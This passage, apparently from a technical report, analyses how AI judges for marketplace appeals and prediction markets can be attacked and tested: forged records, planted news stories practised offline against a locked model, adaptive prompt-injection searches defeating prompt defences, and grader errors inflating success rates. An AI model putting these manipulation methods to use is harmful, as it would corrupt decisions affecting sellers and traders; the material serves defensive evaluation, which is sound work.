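In the earlier example, 1,000 accounts were closed, 100 of them wrongly. If every seller appeals with a good argument, the model would reopen 315 accounts wrongly and 70 rightly. With the gate, the model reopens none itself, and a reviewer who checks every held change has 385 files to read. The reviewer can correct at most 70 of the 100 wrongful closures, because the other 30 appeals didn't change the model's decision and so never reach the reviewer.

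The gate is least useful when the evidence is a statement by the party being judged. An insurer can't decide a theft claim without the claimant's account. If the insurer treats the account as unauthorised, the gate returns whatever the model decides without it, presumably a refusal, but treating it as authorised leaves almost no protection against anything the claimant writes.

The insurer can let the claimant supply only certain facts, such as the date, the place and the items stolen, using a form with no room for argument. It can also ask for evidence it can check, such as a receipt or a police report number. The theory of cheap talk is about claims that can't be verified, so it gives the insurer no reason to ignore this evidence.

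Some claims will remain impossible to check. The insurer can limit how much a person can gain from these, say to $300 a year. If it catches only one false claim in ten, a penalty of more than $3,000 then makes lying unprofitable on average.

### Asking several models

An operator can also put the same case to several models and take a vote. If three models are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

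0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91.

Kota's May 2026 study tested this on 1,189 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi whose outcomes were already known. Three models from different developers received the same packet of up to ten web sources for each question.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.4% |
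| Debate between the models, then a vote | 76.1% |

Voting helped little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, Llama-3.3-70B was also wrong 77% of the time.

The debates in Kota's study barely changed accuracy. Of more than 3,500 answers, 45 changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. These counts don't support Kota's explanation for debate's poor result, which is that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models in the debate test must already have been only about 75–76% accurate before they saw each other's reasoning, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

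Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a vote. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Applied to Kota's three models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.60, the same formula gives 1.4 votes.

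Both studies measured accuracy, not resistance to attack. Kota found that when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. That works for ordinary mistakes, but all three models were given the same sources. If a planted page led all three to the same wrong answer with high confidence, the question would skip human review. Missing evidence can also mislead all three. When asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, they all answered no. He had, but none of the ten sources mentioned it.

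Some evidence suggests that juries also resist attacks. Maloyan found that the adaptive search succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Gemma was the weakest of the five judges tested, so this comparison overstates the committee's advantage, but the committee's rate was also well below the 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest judge. However, attacks built against one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time.

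A majority vote can also make an attack more likely to succeed. If an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each of seven judges independently, it fools a majority 13% of the time. At 60%, it fools a majority 71% of the time, so one judge would be safer than seven. An operator should therefore build an attack against one member of a proposed jury and count how many of the others it fools, because agreement on ordinary cases doesn't show how the judges respond to an attack.

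### Using several sources

Using several sources can limit the damage from a planted page. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* argues that if a result depends equally on n sources, manipulating one of them can move it by at most 1/n. Its model is a weighted average,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that source i gives to an event and the weights add up to 1. A manipulated source can change its own p by at most 1, so it changes P by at most its weight, which is 1/n if all weights are equal.

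A small change in P can reverse a decision. With ten sources and a threshold of 0.5, one source can move P from 0.55 to 0.45. The decision is safe from any single source only if P is more than 0.1 from the threshold.

The bound also holds only if the system computes an average. A language model that reads ten pages together doesn't average them, so a single page with a forged official correction might determine its answer. To make the bound hold, the operator has to run the model separately on each page and average the answers in code. The model then can't combine facts from different pages, so some questions become harder to answer.

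Finally, the sources must be independent, as the proposal acknowledges. If six of ten news pages repeat the same agency report, a false report can move P by up to 0.6, and so can an attacker who exploits a security flaw in software that six of the sites share. An attacker can also set up new websites, so the operator needs a fixed list of approved sources rather than whatever a search returns. One commenter on the proposal objected that an operator with a list of trusted sources could use them directly, without a language model. This is true of sources that publish data in a fixed format, but a model is still useful for extracting facts from prose.

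The contract on territorial control in Ukraine relied on one map, so whoever edited the map could decide the result. The proposal suggests cryptographic proof that data came from a particular website, but an edited map served by the real site would pass that check. Requiring two of three maps to agree would have been safer, provided their makers didn't copy from each other.

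## Publishing the model or keeping it secret

The marketplace also has to decide how much to tell sellers about the model used to settle their appeals. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described the difficulty in his January 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. If the model is closed, people subject to its decisions can't check how it works and have to trust the operator, but if it is open, an attacker can download it, try inputs offline until one works, and submit only that one.

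In practice there are degrees of openness.

| What the marketplace discloses | What a seller can check | How an attacker can practise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | On a substitute model, or through real appeals |
| The name of a commercial model, and the prompt | Whether the model gives her the same verdict | By buying queries |
| The weights and the prompt | The verdict and the calculations behind it | Without limit, and with gradients |

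A commercial model can therefore be closed to inspection and still open to cheap practice.

Buterin returned to the subject in September 2025, when some crypto projects were considering letting AI distribute their funds. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports that he predicted applicants would put jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions) and demands for money wherever they could. He preferred an open market in which many models compete and a human jury evaluates them, so that outsiders profit from finding a model's flaws. Sreeram Kannan, founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, replied that developers would fix jailbreaks fairly quickly. He also doubted that a market could decide which projects deserve money, because that question may never have a correct answer. The 2026 tests of language-model judges support Kannan's prediction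 about fixes for crude instructions, but not for forged records and ordinary-looking arguments.

### Judges who can bet on the result

An AI judge may be easier to accept when the human alternative also has problems. Polymarket, a large prediction market, lets holders of a crypto token called UMA decide disputed outcomes. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a deposit, and it stands unless someone challenges it during a challenge period that lasts two hours to two days. According to Kota, about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. If the dispute continues, token holders vote, those with more tokens get more votes, and UMA fines those who vote for the losing side.

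The Defiant summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026 that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. Briefs (2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis that found 230 contested contracts in April, with more than $1 billion in trading volume.

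These figures show that voters had the opportunity to cheat, but they don't show that any did. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains the argument in UMA's favour that false rulings make people distrust the system and so reduce the value of every voter's tokens. But this deters a voter only if they would lose more on their tokens than they would win on the bet. If a false ruling cut the token's price by 10%, a voter holding $2 million in tokens would lose $200,000, but would still profit if the ruling won them more than that on a bet.

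One contract was a bet on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a "yes" without any evidence of a deal, settling $7 million in bets. A quarter of the tokens is a majority of the votes cast only if turnout is below half, so either turnout was low or the holder had allies. Gensyn is developing an AI-based rival to UMA, so it has an interest in UMA's failures.

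UMA's token holders changed the first proposed answer from "yes" to "no" in the dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) notes that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. The contract hadn't defined a suit, so honest voters could also have disagreed. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. An AI judge would have to interpret the same vague words.

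### Hall's case for a locked judge

In a January 2026 essay for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote about the edited map, proposed replacing such votes with a language model. Whoever creates a contract would name the exact version of the model, the prompt and the sources the model may read, then record a cryptographic commitment to these choices on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders could inspect the arrangement and stay away if they dislike it. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who wins.

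A model holds no tokens and places no bets, and nobody can bribe it. The platform can't reinterpret the rule once it knows who would profit. Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that a model only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known tendencies. His example is a contract on Venezuela's presidential election, with more than $6 million in trades. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed over which account should decide the contract. If a locked model had been the judge, traders could have asked it in advance what it would do if official results and press reports conflicted.

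To test whether models could settle disputes, Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputes that UMA had already settled. The models could search only for information from before each vote. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, on 89.6% of disputes, and the lowest-scoring model agreed on 71.4%. A model that avoided UMA's mistakes would score lower, so agreement with UMA isn't the same as accuracy.

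Hall works with a16z's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. His proposal would create business for the kind of company a16z invests in, so his cost comparisons deserve scrutiny.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* raises a practical objection. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. A losing trader could then rerun the model and get the opposite verdict. In the test by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of disputes, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%. The company EigenAI reports identical outputs in 10,000 test runs. Its method requires everyone who checks a result to use the same model of chip, with software that fixes the order of the calculations.

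### Practising on a locked judge

Hall's argument is much stronger against bribery than against offline input optimisation. Suppose a contract's published prompt tells the model to rely on five news sites. A trader who has bet on the wrong outcome drafts a false story, gives it to the model along with the real coverage, and revises it until the verdict changes. The trader only then pays to get the story onto one of the five sites.

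Hall expects planted stories to be expensive at major outlets and possible at smaller ones, and recommends using several sources. But an attack that would otherwise lose money can become profitable if the attacker can test stories on the model first. If planting a story costs $150,000, a false verdict is worth $1 million, and an untested story works 10% of the time, the attack loses $50,000 on average. If testing raises the success rate to 80%, the attack gains $650,000 on average. These figures exclude the money staked on the bet and any penalty. Testing is useful to the attacker because the judge is predictable, and honest traders rely on the same predictability to anticipate its verdicts.

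The trader still can't know what else the five sites will publish before settlement, so a story that worked in testing may fail. Traders on the other side also have a strong reason to expose a forgery, but a locked judge will receive their objections only if its prompt or sources allow for it. And if someone discovers a weakness after betting opens, the platform can't fix it without breaking its promise not to change the rules.

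Even a rule that leaves nothing to judgment is open to attacks on its input. Polymarket offers a contract on the price of Bitcoin over five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the contract launched, trading in Bitcoin itself spiked at settlement time and the price then swung back sharply. Gensyn describes a contract on the temperature in Paris that depended on one airport sensor. In April 2026 the sensor contradicted every other weather source in the city, one trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities began to examine whether someone had tampered with the sensor.

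A model may also read falsehoods that nobody planted to fool it. Polymarket shows AI-written timelines next to its contracts. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in almost a third of the markets that had them, the timelines cited Associated Press links that didn't lead to real stories.

Gensyn proposes to keep a human vote as a check on the locked model, but to require a large majority to overturn its answer. If the model is wrong with probability ε and overturning it takes a share α of the votes, Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as

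max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

The vulnerability is lowest when α = 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, voters would need a 95% majority to overturn it, and the vulnerability would be 0.0475. Gensyn calculates a vulnerability of 0.5 for a system like UMA's, where people with bets can influence the first answer.

But the 5% error rate has to hold under attack. If a practised forgery raises the error rate on one contract to 60%, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is worse than UMA. An attacker would then need only slightly more than 5% of the votes to stop everyone else correcting the mistake. Gensyn acknowledges that predictable errors make a judge cheap to attack, and leaves attacks on sources for later work. Its suggested audit on past questions would miss this problem because it measures the error rate when nobody is attacking.

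### Making practice harder

Limiting queries helps only if attackers can't get the model elsewhere. Suppose the marketplace trains its own model and allows two appeals per account each year. The successful attacks on Jev that added no facts took 14 queries on average, which an attacker with seven accounts could make in a year. The search would probably take longer, though, because the marketplace would reveal only its decision, while Jev also revealed probabilities. Slow answers also help, since 100 attempts in sequence take almost two years if each appeal takes a week. The limit shouldn't apply to a seller who brings new evidence from the courier, since she may have a good reason to appeal a third time.

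Delayed publication lets sellers check the model after it has stopped making decisions. At the start of a quarter, the marketplace publishes a hash of the model, the prompt and a secret random number. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file but doesn't reveal the file's contents. The random number prevents people from confirming guesses about the model and prompt. At the end of the quarter, the marketplace publishes all three, and sellers can confirm that they match the hash and rerun their own appeals.

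Attackers can then practise on the old model, which works very well unless the new one is very different. Each quarter's new model needs another round of testing and may decide the same appeal differently. A seller whose account the marketplace closed by mistake could wait three months for the evidence. The approach wouldn't work for Hall's traders, because they want to inspect the judge before they bet.

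The marketplace could instead publish five models and pick one at random after each appeal arrives. An attack that always fools one of them and never the others would then work 20% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An attacker could also search for a letter that fools all five. The models in Kota's study tended to fail on the same questions, which suggests that such letters may exist. A majority vote of the five would be safer against an attack that fools only two, which would work 40% of the time under random choice but never under the vote.

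Random choice can also give two sellers with identical records different verdicts. And the marketplace mustn't control the draw, or it could keep drawing until it gets the verdict it wants.

### Proving which model ran

When a model is closed, sellers don't know whether the marketplace used the model it committed to. Trusted hardware offers some assurance by running the model in a protected part of a chip, which signs a statement of what software it ran, much as the Orb signs its iris codes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using servers with such hardware to protect both customers' data and a model's weights.

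The main weakness is physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection declared for Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. If the marketplace owns the machine, sellers are relying on a chip held by the party they want to check. Renting the machine from a cloud company would reduce this problem.

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in any hardware. The marketplace publishes a commitment to the weights W and proves that

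y = F(W, x, r),

where x is everything the model read, y is its verdict, r is a random seed that the marketplace didn't choose and F is the calculation. The prover turns each step of the calculation into equations, and the verifier tests them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

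These proofs used to require an extremely large amount of computation. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's note on a talk in May, puts the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times the computation needed to run the model. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported a system whose proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the original run. The table also includes results from *Maverick* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware and tasks differ, so the systems can't be ranked by these times.

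| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One run | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Solberg |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | A run with 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 CPU threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | One token after 1,024 tokens | 58.8 seconds on one H100 | *Maverick* |
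| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Solberg |

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. By default each proof covers a single token, which is enough for a verdict if the model answers with one word. But the rule, the record and the seller's letter would all have to fit within 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project, aims to hide the operator's prompt as well. It reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

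Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proofs for a million appeals of that length would cost $64,000, but proofs for only the 2% that sellers dispute would cost $1,280. The marketplace can wait for a dispute before making a proof, because Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. This also keeps the verdict from changing when someone reruns the model.

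However, the whole-number version is a slightly different model. On a test with Wikipedia text, it predicted the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. An operator has to run accuracy and attack tests on the version it will use.

Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little of the model. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so sellers could do it by pooling the 20,000 proofs in the example above. Sable therefore suits models that are already public. It helps people check an open judge but doesn't stop attackers from practising on it.

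Some checks need much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then checks a sample of it, though a sample can miss a small alteration. *Maverick* has the user's computer check the calculation, which requires storing 3.3 GB for Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB.

### What a proof leaves out

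If a forged record fools the committed model, the operator can still prove that the model gave the resulting verdict. The proof does not show whether the record is true, whether the rule is fair, whether the model resists attacks or how the operator trained it. Separate work, including *zkLLMPoT* (2026), tries to prove facts about training.

The seller also has to know what x contains. Solberg warns that a server could add a hidden instruction before the user's text, so the user should receive the whole input and reject a proof about any other input. For sellers to be able to check its verdicts this way, the marketplace has to show them its prompt.

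An operator might also discard verdicts it dislikes. If the model picks its words partly at random, the operator could refuse to answer until a random seed produces the verdict it wants. Solberg suggests that users count refusals. A simpler remedy for an AI enforcer is to always take the model's most likely answer, so that the seed has no effect.

### Reasons for the people being judged

A seller who has lost her account needs to know which rule the marketplace applied, which facts it relied on, and how to correct them. The law may entitle her to some of this. She has little use for the model's billions of weights, and she can't learn why she lost her account from a proof that the marketplace ran the right model.

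Giving reasons for a refusal can also help attackers, because the reasons reveal more than the refusal alone. If the toy lender tells an applicant that her utilisation counted against her, she learns which number to change. How much this matters depends on where the lender gets the number. If applicants report it themselves, they learn what to lie about. If it comes from the credit bureau, the explanation is much less useful for fraud, though it may lead applicants to improve their creditworthiness or to game the number.

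Secrecy also affects people unequally. A fraud ring or a busy broker sees many decisions and can work out much of a hidden rule, while someone applying for their first loan sees only one. A lender that refuses to explain its decisions may therefore hide its rule from honest applicants but fail to hide it from its most capable attackers.

The marketplace has the strongest case for publishing its late-shipping rule, because code applies it to records that sellers can't edit. Sellers who read the formula learn to ship on time or to get the courier to confirm its delays. Secrecy is more useful when a model has to weigh a seller's own words, but it mostly delays attacks, since attackers can practise on substitute models and the weights may leak. The marketplace should test such a model as if attackers already had a copy. It could also give an independent auditor full access and publish the flip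 rates the auditor measures, so that sellers know how easily the model can be fooled but don't have a copy to practise on.

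## Testing whether the defences hold

A flip rate means little without a description of the attack that produced it. An auditor of the marketplace's appeals model could get a low rate by using a weak attack, so the auditor should set the rules of the test in advance.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the threat model and what counts as a success. At the marketplace, testers might control only the seller's letter, and succeed when the model reopens an account that should stay closed.
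2. Collect cases that the model decides correctly. Run each one several times without an attack, because some verdicts change by themselves.
3. Attack every case within a stated budget, such as 100 queries and $5 of computing.
4. Tell the testers how the defence works, and let them change the attack to get around it.
5. Have people check that the flipped verdicts are wrong, without telling them which attack produced each one.
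6. Run the defended system on honest cases, and report how many it gets wrong, delays or sends to a person.

The test needs correct answers that don't come from another model. For part of their study of Jev, Wang and colleagues wrote records whose answers a program could compute. The marketplace could do the same by inventing order histories and applying its 10% formula to them. If its rule uses the word "repeatedly" instead of a formula, several reviewers have to agree on each answer before the test, and the auditor has to drop the cases they disagree on. A letter can probably sway the model most easily in those cases, so the measured flip rate will be too low.

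Testing more cases also gives a more precise estimate of how often an attack succeeds. The main attack on Jev flipped 34.7% of 216 decisions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28.7% to 41.3%. With 60 cases the interval would be almost twice as wide.

### Recorded attacks and adaptive ones

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay attacks that worked before. Wang and colleagues replayed the 75 sets of comments that had flipped Jev's decisions. They then ran an adaptive attack, repeating the whole search against each defence on about 60 cases to find comments that worked despite it.

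| Defence | Recorded attacks blocked | Fall in successes after the attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that comments are unverified opinions | 55% | 30% |
| Put markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| Replace the spaces in the comments with a marker | 49% | 24% |
| Repeat the question after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Send low-confidence answers to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Discard comments that seem to reinterpret the question | 65% | 62% |

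The first four defences change only the prompt. They blocked 41–57% of recorded attacks but reduced the adaptive attack's successes by only 24–38%. The recorded comments came from a search fitted to the undefended model, so almost any change to the prompt makes some of them fail. The adaptive attack runs a new search using feedback from the defended model. The filter in the last row caught 46 of the 51 recorded comments that reinterpreted the question, but six of the adaptive attack's eight successes against it used other kinds of argument.

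The adaptive attack succeeded 13 to 16 times against the four prompt defences, compared with 21, 22 and 24 times in three runs without any defence. The test shows that the defences help a little, but the numbers are too small to rank them.

The defences also differed in how much they affected honest users. Jev was right on 219 of 300 unaltered cases without a defence and on 214 to 220 with the prompt defences, so those defences barely changed its accuracy. Sending low-confidence answers to a person would have escalated 26% of the correct decisions. Nobody measured how many helpful comments the filter would discard.

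Replaying a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, the training method that separates instructions from data. A later version of SecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones.

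Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much a successful attack costs. They attacked chatbots and agents, not AI judges. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the original tests, but they don't show how often a seller with a few dollars to spend would win an appeal.

Some adaptive attacks need no computing. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a layered defence for models that look up documents, and found that an attacker could evade the first layer by leaving out one formatting choice, because that layer relied entirely on a single indicator. Replaying known attacks also becomes less informative as developers train models on them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three recent Claude models stopped nearly all fixed disguises of harmful requests, and most of the remaining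 successes came from adaptive attacks.

An attacker can't defeat the Provenance Gate with better wording, because its output doesn't depend on outside text. Testers should instead try to get text into the record under the wrong label.

### Defences that hide gradients

A defence can also make an attack fail without removing the weakness. Suppose the toy lender rounds utilisation to the nearest 0.1 before scoring. As with decision trees, tiny changes then usually leave the score the same, so an attack that follows gradients can't find which way to change utilisation. But an applicant at 0.60 can ignore the rounding and use the slope of the original model, which shows that lowering her utilisation raises her score. If she lowers it to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, her score rises from −0.4 to 0.2 and she gets the loan. Rounding has increased the change she needs only from 0.134 to just over 0.15.

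*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that attackers use, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Where a defence used steps like rounding, the attack replaced them with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Where a defence added randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The other two used adversarial training, and the better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

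Athalye and colleagues listed signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps
- an attack that only queries the model beats one with access to its internals
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails sometimes

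The fraud-model test by Fok and colleagues, described earlier, showed the fourth sign. The last sign needs careful interpretation with tabular data, because if an applicant can't alter her bureau record, even unlimited changes to the other fields may not get her a loan.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still be hiding its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, though it doesn't cover every case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, finds that no single procedure yet detects hidden gradients in all kinds of system.

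Some new defences are designed to mislead attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that misdirects attackers who estimate gradients from a model's scores. Its developers tried two adaptive attacks and reported results for the more successful one. The defence withstood that attack better than two rival defences did. Reporting the worst result is good practice, but the developers chose the attacks and ran the tests themselves. An independent tester should add an attack that searches using only the model's decisions, as well as attacks transferred from a substitute model.

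### What zero successes prove

If testers make 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all fail, the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%, because the probability of 300 failures, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, falls to 5% when p is 0.00994. Attackers who make 100,000 comparable attempts could therefore expect up to about 1,000 successes. After n attempts with no successes, the bound is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 failed attempts. Attackers could then still expect up to about ten successes in 100,000 attempts.

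Attack attempts are often not independent. In a July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the model as a web-browsing agent in 129 scenarios, with ten prompt injections in each. None succeeded with all safeguards on. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. If the ten attempts in a scenario always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to only 129 attempts and the bound is 2.3%.

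The bound also applies only to attackers like the testers. In September, Anthropic published results for two versions of an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. Both made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios, but Gray Swan had trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, without extra safeguards | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
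| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |

With 8,000 independent attempts, the sampling error on the 2.7% rate would be less than half a percentage point, but the better attacker raised the rate by 88 points. It also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so testing with a weak attack can mislead even an operator who only wants to choose between two models. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it. An attacker who buys access to the marketplace's model and practises on her own appeal has a similar advantage.

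### Success against the attacker's budget

A single success rate also doesn't show how many attempts the attacker had. The table compares Gray Swan's results for an older model, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with rates calculated from the formula for independent attempts.

| Attempts | Observed success | Success if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
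|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The observed rate rises more slowly because some cases are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that on any one case, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Averaged over many cases, that chance shrinks much more slowly, because once attempts have succeeded on the easy cases, mostly hard ones remain.

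This also explains why the same test can produce two very different figures. In Anthropic's July report, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 in the coding scenarios succeeded, but in 13 of the 40 scenarios at least one attempt succeeded within 200 tries. A seller needs only one success on her own case, so the second figure is closer to what matters to her.

A tester should plot the share of cases flipped at least once within a given budget against the size of that budget, in queries or dollars. Each step along the budget axis should multiply the budget by ten. Recorded attacks, adaptive search and human testers each need their own line. The operator can then compare the results with what a wrong verdict is worth to an attacker. If $50 of searching flips 30% of cases and a reopened account is worth $2,000 to a seller, the search pays unless the penalties are large.

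The rate at which repeated attacks succeed differs between settings, even for one model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

If an attack's success rate levels off as the number of queries grows, that shows only that more queries don't help that particular attack, not that the system is safe. Every successful attack on Jev took at most 64 of the 100 queries allowed, so a larger allowance would probably have added few successes. But a stronger writing model raised the flip rate a lot.

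### Errors in automated grading

Adaptive tests produce thousands of results, so testers often use a language model to decide which attacks worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this method on attacks meant to make chatbots produce harmful text. People reviewed 6,642 outputs that one automated grader had marked as harmful and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. Four other graders then judged a balanced sample of these outputs and were only slightly more accurate than chance.

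The comparison with a coin toss applies to difficult outputs. The sample left out everything the first grader had passed, including plain refusals that any grader would recognise, so accuracy would be higher on a normal mix of outputs. But testers report the outputs a grader flags, and most of those were false alarms.

Repeated attempts make a grader's errors more likely to inflate an attack's success rate. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, an attack that fails 200 times has an 87% chance of at least one false success. In one study, an attack tried up to 10,000 versions of each request. In one comparison, it looked strongest before correction for grader errors and was weakest afterwards. The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of attempts marked as successes that really were. With a precision of 22%, a reported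 success rate of 40% becomes about 9%. Precision varied between attacks and models, so testers have to measure it separately for each. The correction doesn't account for real successes that the grader missed.

Using several graders doesn't solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which graders agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The study of three Claude models counted a success only if at least four of five grader models agreed. This probably removes many false alarms, but not the errors the graders share.

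Testing an AI enforcer is easier in one respect, because ordinary code can detect that a verdict has changed from "closed" to "reopened". The operator needs a grader only to decide whether the added text changed the correct verdict. Wang and colleagues tested their two automated graders for this task on 30 comments, 20 of which broke the attack's rules. Both graders caught all 20, though one also rejected three of the ten acceptable comments. An operator can mix known cases like these into every batch and have people check a random sample of both the successes and the failures.

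### Retesting after changes

A passed test applies only to the version of the whole system that was tested. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best prompt defence varied by model. Across five of the models, replacing spaces with a marker blocked more of the recorded attacks than any other defence on three, but fewer than any other on one. An operator who upgrades the model may therefore also need to change the defence.

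Changes to the system around a model also affect its robustness. When a safety filter flags a request, Anthropic's products sometimes send it to an older model. The September coding tests included this step. Under the first attacker, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, and all the successful attacks were on requests it answered. For Opus 5, the attack success rate was 0.56% in July without this step and 2.7% in September with it. The older model handled 57% of the requests in that September test.

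Settings can also change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that a changed default had turned on extended reasoning in tests it had labelled as running without it. An operator should record every setting and rerun the tests after any change to the model, prompt, threshold, data sources or backup model. Replaying recorded attacks is a quick first check. If an old attack works again, something has gone wrong, but if they all fail, the operator still needs an adaptive test.

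### Monitoring and bounties

Between tests, an operator can check its own records for signs that someone is searching for a way past the system. Someone who searches by submitting real appeals will leave a series of similar letters. A search for the toy lender's cut-off leaves applications that differ in one field and have scores that move closer to 0. The operator should compare applications across accounts that share a device, address or broker, since a fraud ring will spread its attempts over several accounts.

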